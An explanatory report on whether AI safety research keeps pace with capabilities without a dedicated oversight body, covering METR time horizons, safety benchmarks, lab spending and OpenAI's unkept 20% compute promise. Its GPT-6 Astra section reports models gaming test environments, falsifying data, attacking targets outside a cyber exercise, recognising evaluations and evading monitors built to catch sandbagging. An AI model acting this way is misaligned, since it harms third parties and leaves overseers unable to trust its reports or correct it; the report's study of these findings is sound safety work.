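# Whether AI safety research can keep pace with AI capabilities without a dedicated oversight body

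## The argument and its premises

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs also employ many of the researchers who try to make the models safe, and they decide how much money, computing power and time that work gets. Many researchers, and by 2026 several heads of AI companies, believe that safety work is falling behind advances in capabilities and that nobody outside the labs has both the knowledge and the authority to correct this.

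Capability research aims to make AI models able to do more, for example by teaching a model that can suggest a hotel to plan and book the whole trip. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause serious harm, or to show how likely they are to cause it. For example, a safety researcher might check whether the booking model will give away a customer's card number when a web page contains a hidden instruction to do so, and then train it not to. The two kinds of research overlap, since a model that follows its user's instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

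Assurance is evidence good enough for an outsider to judge whether a model is safe for a given use. The buyer of a used car cannot see whether the brakes work but can read the certificate from the garage that tested them. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records needs similar evidence. A lab may have made its model quite safe and still lack the evidence to convince the hospital.

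Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab that made it, before or without public release, as when engineers let an unreleased model write the company's own software. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the practice, acknowledges throughout that outsiders know little about how labs do this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployment matters even to people who use only released products. If a lab's best models speed up its research, decisions inside the company determine which products the public gets and how soon, and an overseer who looked only at released models would see the effects of those decisions late. Internal use also lacks even the crude check that comes from users noticing when a released product misbehaves, which often leads the company to fix it.

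### What an oversight body can do

An oversight body here means an organisation outside the labs that can inspect their work, set requirements for it, stop an activity, and punish breaches. Many organisations have one of these powers. For example, a university group that tests a model at a lab's invitation can carry out limited inspections but has none of the other powers.

Aviation has a regulator with all four. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX soon after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries, CBS News reported. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grounded 171 aircraft of the same type until each had passed an FAA-approved inspection. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) describes the later steps.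 The agency stopped Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX. It audited Boeing and the fuselage maker Spirit AeroSystems for six weeks, found faults in how they controlled manufacturing and handled parts, and put more inspectors in both companies' factories. It gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to correct the faults. Twenty months after the blowout, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of only $3,139,319, the most that the law allowed.

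The powers depend on each other. The FAA's inspectors listed the faults that Boeing's plan had to address, and Boeing had a strong reason to write a good plan while the agency was limiting its production. A body with the same powers over AI could enter a lab, examine an unreleased model, set the tests it must pass, halt its training or internal use until it passed them, and fine a lab that went ahead anyway.

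### Where the worry comes from

The worry is older than today's AI, and scholars of law and technology call its general form the pacing problem. Marchant and Allenby used the phrase as the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Technology speeds up while legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to change their own rules, and courts take years to decide a case. Some new activities are then left with rules that legislators wrote for older machines, or with no rules at all.

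David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had described a deeper difficulty in 1980, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In a technology's early stages, when society could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". A fast enough legislature would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators still could not know enough about the harms while the technology was easy to control.

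Collingridge thought there was hope of controlling technology. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about keeping mistakes correctable. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, and to prefer many small production units to a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits that advice badly, because a few companies train a few very large models in enormous data centres, and a growing number of other businesses build on them.

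Experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, treats knowledge of a risk and the capacity to act on it as separate conditions, and finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Knowledge of the risks of nuclear power and civil aviation was poor, because the systems are complicated and the worst accidents are so rare that few operators ever learn from one. Control was nevertheless strong, because engineers could build in layers of redundant protection, a limited number of competent organisations ran the plants and the aircraft, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle.

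AI has some of this, since frontier labs are few and technically competent. But there is no general agreement that AI needs strict control, and labs' safeguards have nothing like the operating record of a reactor's. The article also discusses risky biology research, which governments could pause partly because they funded it, whereas frontier labs fund their own work. It also lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where a single name covers so many activities that rules tend to restrict the wrong ones. That objection is weaker against a body that deals only with a handful of frontier labs.

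The best-known statement of the worry about AI in particular is a short consensus paper that first appeared in October 2023. The version published in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), states that "AI safety research is lagging". It supports this with an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, which is weak evidence because it omits labs' unpublished work. Its better argument is about the nature of safety research. A company can make a model more capable by training a bigger one with more computing power, but more computing power does not by itself show whether a model's persuasive answer is true, or whether the model behaves well only because it is being tested.

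Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted regulators to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. Governments, they wrote, should stand ready to license that development, halt it, and hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. These requests cover all four powers, but Bengio and colleagues refer to "institutions" in the plural and do not require a single new body to hold all of them.

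*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is milder. It came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, and its contributors, who took part in a personal capacity, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They called for faster investment in safety research so that it could "keep pace with commercially driven growth in system capabilities". They defined assurance, more broadly than this report does, as the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended. They described technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and left policy research out of their scope. People who work at the labs have therefore endorsed speeding up safety research, though they did not ask in that document for anyone to oversee them.

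### The five premises

The full argument for a new body, which proposals from 2026 take up in different forms, runs as follows.

1. Capabilities advance faster than the means of making AI systems safe and of showing that they are.
2. Labs give safety research too little, and they lose the people who do it.
3. Competition keeps any one lab from correcting this alone.
4. AI systems that do safety research will not close the gap by themselves.
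5. No existing outside body can correct it.

Therefore safety will not keep pace with capabilities unless someone creates a body that can make it do so.

This is an argument by elimination. It starts with a gap between safety research and capabilities, then rules out three ways the gap might close without a new institution: labs reform themselves, AI does the missing research, or an existing authority steps in. Each step needs its own evidence. A high-profile resignation from a lab, for instance, may be evidence of how labs treat their staff, but it is hardly any evidence of whether an existing regulator could intervene.

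If evaluators learned to rule out a stated danger in each new model before the lab put it to use, and could keep doing so as models improved, that would seriously undermine the claim that capabilities are outrunning safety, regardless of budgets. A long halt in the growth of capabilities would undermine it too. Bengio and colleagues point out that present tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one. Some evidence in the 2024 paper counts against the claim, since the same researchers grant that some aspects of robustness, a model's reliability in unfamiliar situations, improve as models get larger, although others stay the same or get worse.

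The complaint about how labs treat safety research combines a claim about money with a claim about people, and either could be wrong without the other. Audited accounts might show that the labs spend a lot, but judging whether they spend too little requires a standard for how much is enough. Bengio and colleagues demanded the one-third figure without estimating what the work would cost. Evidence that extra money buys little progress would weaken the complaint more, since it is hard to blame a lab for not funding research that nobody knows how to do. The claim about people would be weaker if safety researchers left no more often than their colleagues, or if those who left continued the same work elsewhere with the same access to models.

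A lab would refute the claim about competition if it held back a profitable model on safety grounds, kept holding it back while rivals released theirs, and stayed at the frontier afterwards. If labs made an agreement and kept it through a real temptation to break it, they would show that they can correct the problem together even if none can do so alone. That would refute the conclusion but leave the premise intact. The Singapore contributors saw some room for this kind of cooperation. Boeing and Airbus compete but still collaborate on safety information and standards, and AI developers might likewise share risk thresholds and verification methods. But a lab gives up little by sharing a test and can lose a great deal by delaying a release, so its willingness to share is poor evidence that it would wait.

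People who expect AI to do the safety research assume that models will speed it up enough to offset what they add to capability research, and that human researchers will be able to tell whether the results are right. If both premises hold, the gap could close without a new institution. Bengio and colleagues considered this reasoning circular, because people must learn how to make AI systems safe before they can rely on powerful AI-based defences. People might avoid this problem, for example, if weaker models that they already have good reason to trust can check the work of stronger ones. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because much of the evidence lies in how labs use unreleased models.

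The premise that no outside body can correct the problem would be false if an existing organisation could inspect a frontier lab, set binding requirements, halt its work and punish non-compliance. It might also be false if two or three organisations divided these powers, with one able to inspect and another to fine, and shared information. Public institutes and laws for frontier AI already exist, so the premise depends on what powers they provide and whether those powers can be used in time.

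### Whether such a body would work

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that the new body would do its job. None of the four powers produces safety research. The body could hold labs back until the research caught up, or require them to do more of it. Either way, it would need staff who can tell good safety evidence from bad. Bengio and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could build that expertise quickly, so they proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. Developers would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system stays within set limits, supported by evidence and falsifiable claims. The body's staff would still have to judge the case, and the lab that wrote the case will know the model better than they do.

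The FAA had all its powers before flight 1282 took off. Boeing delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have kept the door plug in place, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, first blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers. But the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* also lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause.

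Part of the difficulty is that the FAA relies on Boeing employees for expertise. It authorises qualified employees to certify aircraft on its behalf, on condition that they act independently of the company's commercial aims. The FAA found that a Boeing employee outside this group had pressed one of them to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. Soon after the blowout, the FAA had said it would consider moving such functions to independent third parties. Infobae reported that the FAA gave Boeing back the authority to certify the 737 MAX and the 787 in July 2026. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate committee that investigated the accident, said Boeing could easily absorb the fine as a cost of doing business.

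A new AI body would probably have to rely on the labs in the same way, at least at first. But fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined over decades, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, so a regulator can miss a good deal and still be worth having. Aviation regulators, however, work with standardised aircraft and careful records of small failures that warn of larger ones. An AI body would have to build such records while the labs kept replacing the models they described.

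## What keeping pace means and how it can be measured

The first of the five premises is that capabilities advance faster than the means of making AI systems safe and showing that they are. "Keeping pace" can mean different things. Some people mean inputs, and want safety to get a growing share of researchers, money and computing power. Others mean methods, and want a technique for preventing a danger to exist before a lab builds the models that pose it. Others mean assurance, and want someone to be able to tell whether a model is safe before anyone uses it.

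A lab can succeed in one sense and fail in another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend) grew more in absolute terms in 2026 than its work in any other major research area. This is a good sign for inputs, but it does not show that safety's share of the work grew. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, behaved better than its predecessor in most of the company's tests, which suggests that methods improved. But OpenAI found it harder to detect misbehaviour by reading Astra's reasoning, so assurance got worse in at least that respect. Conversely, if testers proved that a model had a dangerous flaw that nobody knew how to remove, that would be a success for assurance but a failure of methods.

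Inputs matter mainly to the second premise, which is about how labs treat safety research. The first premise depends on methods and assurance, and testing it means comparing how fast they advance with how fast capabilities do.

### Timing capabilities

The best-known measure of that speed comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

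*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt well over a hundred tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

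P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where t is the human time and a and b are numbers chosen to fit that model's record. The chance of success is one half where a = b ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. A model with a given horizon does not necessarily have an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes in an earlier estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

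*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values for the models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last row is METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
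| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

How fast the horizon is growing depends on the start date. The 2025 paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, roughly a threefold increase each year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that doubling may have sped up to every four months in 2024, which would be an eightfold increase a year. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about a seventeenfold increase a year. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Most later estimates of the doubling time are near four months.

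METR distrusts its newest values because fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little evidence for an upper limit, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

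Cheating makes horizons even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited faults in the test environment, or used methods the task forbade, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The model's estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted those attempts.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities as both improving and getting harder to measure. In November, METR replaced part of its time horizon measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can mark,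 but models did worse on tasks that required judgment and fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests), so it does not depend on any one set of tasks. A statistical model estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the AI models' ability together, so the index can compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen steadily, by 14 or 15 points a year.

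A steady rise in the ECI corresponds to an exponential rise in the time horizon, so the two measures agree better than they seem to. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR measured. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

The public record may understate how fast capabilities are advancing inside the labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unpublished data about the company's models. METR estimated that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI-assisted research was the likely cause of most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimate has a wide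 uncertainty range, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate had not changed apart from one jump. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR has also tried a measure in dollars, with more modest results. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which a human expert achieves more improvement than an AI agent for the same money. METR set six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already improved in 82 documented steps. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and agents were cheaper than people only for small gains.

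### Why safety has no matching clock

Labs and evaluators keep producing ways to measure how fast capabilities advance. In November, OpenAI proposed that labs publish how well their models predict text after the first stage of training and use the figure to regulate the speed of development (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). Safety research has no comparable measure. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, it used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research, but did not try to establish whether the model was aligned.

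Part of the reason is that tests are better at demonstrating a danger than at ruling it out, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out. If testers watch 3,000 runs and see no failures, the usual statistical rule still allows a true failure rate as high as one in a thousand, so a model that does a million such jobs could fail a thousand times. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

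Safety also lacks a common unit of measurement. Capability tasks can be compared by how long they take people, whether five minutes or five hours, but no similar scale exists for comparing a leaked password with a fraudulent payment or a falsified experiment. Safety tests also change too often to produce a long series of comparable results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, warns against comparing its scores with most of those in earlier cards because policies, graders and data change. OpenAI had dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored almost perfectly on them.

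Safety scores that rise over time may be measuring capability. Ren and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard capability tests. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of scores varies most, to give each model a single capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

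Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. A lab could report progress on such a benchmark after simply training a bigger model. But more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, since they knew more of everything, and on some measures of harmful conduct in text-based games. Correlations were weaker for some tests of calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

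A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better even if scores on that test correlate highly with capability, and it would be good news if most dangers faded as models grew. But such improvements would have come without any safety research, so they are not evidence that safety research is keeping pace. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to concentrate on safety properties that do not improve with capability. Their evidence is from 2024 and mostly concerns models answering questions, whereas the newer tests evaluate agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. It would be useful to check whether scores on these tests also correlate with capability, but that requires results from many models, and a system card typically compares a new model with a few earlier ones from the same lab.

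### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

The evidence can be hard to interpret even when a lab publishes a great deal, as with GPT-6 Astra. In one benchmark, OpenAI gave the model ambiguous instructions in simulated workplace programs for email, browsing and sales. Every task had a safe solution, but the model could also cause harm, such as by making an unauthorised payment. Astra produced a misaligned outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

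Those figures were measured without OpenAI's confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must ask the user for approval. With the policy, which users get by default, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. That is still a large improvement, but smaller than the one in the headline figures.

Astra also resisted attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' defences, hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. Training aimed at a known weakness is a plausible example of safety methods keeping pace.

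A good score means less if the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. OpenAI checked for this in a simulation based on 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. Monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. So the improvement probably does not come only from tests that Astra openly recognised. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra tends to write less of its reasoning.

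The outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher effort settings and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

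The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had the opposite difficulty, because it did see misbehaviour. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, such as open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, that fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes noticed real faults in the simulation. The result would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, but AISI could not yet tell whether that was the case. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without being asked to, though it warned that its tests covered a narrow range of behaviour.

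In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or software read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This was one of the best ways to learn whether a model had made a mistake or meant to do harm. It works less well on Astra, partly because Astra's reasoning is often shorter and leaves out what a monitor would need. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5.

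When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test without being noticed, it could evade monitors built to catch that behavior. If Astra did so of its own accord, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as quoted by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. In another experiment, a monitor that saw both Astra's actions and its reasoning, and was set to flag anything suspicious, caught nearly all of Astra's attempts at sabotage. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system sometimes failed to treat such attempts as urgent. In most of these tests, OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade detection, so the results show what it can do but provide little evidence of how often it would try.

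OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside innocent-looking text. That limits the danger to tasks simple enough for Astra to do without writing out its reasoning, but those tasks are getting longer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier forecast about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is therefore losing its value as a safety method much sooner than they expected.

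The tests are good evidence that Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol in the kinds of situations OpenAI tested. They are much weaker evidence about what Astra does when it thinks nobody is watching, which is where an outsider most needs assurance. OpenAI released Astra because it behaved better, but acknowledged that a few more declines of this kind would seriously reduce its confidence in its monitoring. Astra's case supports the first premise when applied to assurance, but counts somewhat against it when applied to methods.

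### Is the speed of capabilities the right thing to measure?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that how fast capabilities improve is a poor guide to how fast danger grows. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between what a model can do, the products that companies build on it, and how widely people adopt those products. Most effects on society come with adoption, which is slow, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. A hospital will likewise want evidence and staff training before it uses a model to treat patients. If this is right, society has much longer to find safeguards than METR's chart suggests, and it can learn from small failures in the meantime.

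The argument is persuasive about hospitals but weaker about the labs, which adopt their own models almost at once. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Some harms can also occur before a model is adopted. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary precautions, such as isolating agents properly and limiting their permissions, are the remedy for such failures, and OpenAI did tighten these controls afterwards. But a lab needs those precautions in place before it runs the model, so slow adoption by hospitals gives it no extra time.

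Others doubt the measurements themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and its human times come from a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of the point about tasks, acknowledging that they are cleaner than real work and that the people it timed knew as little about the project as a new employee would. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, so a 12-hour horizon in software does not imply a 12-hour horizon in law or medicine.

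Naam calculates that on real research tasks inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time at jobs that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each, so Naam puts more weight on the growth rate. He finds that the length of OpenAI's real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts require. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

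However, June to October is a short period, and OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. In March, its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend since 2019, though it may be slower than doubling every four months. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they vary greatly with the kind of work.

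Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon do months of research unaided. It weakens the first premise less, because that premise does not require capabilities to accelerate. A steady rate of progress is enough if each new model weakens the methods used to check the last one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the outside tests of the older model are only indirect evidence about the new one.

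## How much goes into safety research, and what more would buy

The second premise begins with the claim that labs give too few resources to safety research. Judging this requires some idea of how much the research gets now and how much more safety a larger share would produce. Papers, staff, money and computing power are all rough measures of the current effort, but the estimates differ, partly because people disagree about what counts as safety research.

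### Papers

Safety research is easiest to measure by counting papers, because they are public. A study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which Semafor reported on in 2024, found that 2% of AI research was about safety. The share was 5% among papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021.

Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those accepted at the leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These figures come from a language model that sorted the papers by title and abstract.

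Growth probably does not explain the whole difference between 2% and 8.3%. ETO looked at AI research in general, while the three conferences are a small and selective part of it. The definitions of safety research also differ. ETO had to write its own because the field has no authoritative journal, no category in the main research repositories and no accepted rule about what belongs. For example, a paper on whether a self-driving car's camera can recognise pedestrians in fog counts as safety research if the definition covers reliability in general, but not if it covers only advanced models that might deceive people or escape their control.

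Some definitions of safety research also exclude work done after a system is released. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that a recent survey covered only technical work done before deployment. Such a survey would leave out a study of how a chatbot affects its users over several months. Money may not be the main obstacle to such studies. Outside researchers need access to records of how people use the models, and the paper suggests that they will probably also need legal protection from liability.

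Paper counts mostly cover research at universities, while the premise is about AI labs, which publish only some of their work. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, the organisations with the most safety articles are Carnegie Mellon University (646), Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (452) and Stanford University (445).

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the labs' own papers, but warns that the result may have little to do with how much the companies actually devote to safety. A lab has good reason to publish a method that makes models safer, since the paper improves its reputation and has little downside. It has equally good reason to keep a better training method secret. Safety could therefore make up a much larger share of a lab's publications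 than of its work.

### Staff and money

Any estimate of the number of full-time safety researchers also depends on the definition of safety research. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An AI company might employ some people to train models to ignore hidden instructions, others to protect its computers from thieves, and others to advise governments on regulation. A narrow definition includes only the first group, while a wide one might include all three.

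Charitable foundations also fund safety research, including METR's. Their grants add to the total effort, but they are weak evidence of whether the labs spend enough. A grant also does not give an outside researcher access to an unreleased model.

A lab's own accounts are more informative. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses it to estimate where the company's spending on computing power went.

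| Use of computing power | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the spending in 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%. These figures don't separate safety research from capability research. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split.

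In an earlier draft of the document that Reuters had seen, Anthropic did not disclose what it had spent on safety research and described the returns on that spending as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

Of the resources safety research needs, money is probably the least scarce. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Computing power is harder to get, because Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead and customers want more than the company can supply. So for the next year or so, a safety team can get many more chips only if customers or capability researchers get fewer.

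In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on safety research for a sample week in July. About 6% of the computing power used for AI research that week went to safety, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out itself, the figure was 12%.

Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. If work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so a wider definition of safety research would raise the share. It also cautioned, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's misbehaviour, for example, uses little computing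 power but costs a month's salary. But the estimates cover only one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic both chose the week and did the counting.

If the 6% applied to all the training, research and internal use covered by the filing for the first half of 2026, the computing power for safety would have cost about $360 million, or 4% of Anthropic's total computing bill. The true figure could be quite different, since staff also use Claude for work that is not research. No frontier lab appears to have published an audited figure for safety's share of its spending or computing power.

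### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best documented promise of resources for safety. On 5 July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, which had four years to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024).

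OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the promise didn't cover anything it bought later. A fixed amount like this becomes a smaller share of the total as a lab adds chips. If a lab starts with 100,000 chips, permanently reserves 20,000 for safety and doubles its stock every year, the safety team has 20% of the total at first, 10% after one year and 2.5% after three.

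The promise could mean even less if the 20% is a total over the four years. In the same example, the team would then have 5,000 chips at a time, which would be 0.6% of the lab's stock after three years. Quartz reported that, according to one person familiar with the matter, OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% each year.

On either reading, OpenAI seems to have broken the promise. Unnamed sources told Fortune that the team never received the computing power it was due (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Quartz's summary of the Fortune report adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models.

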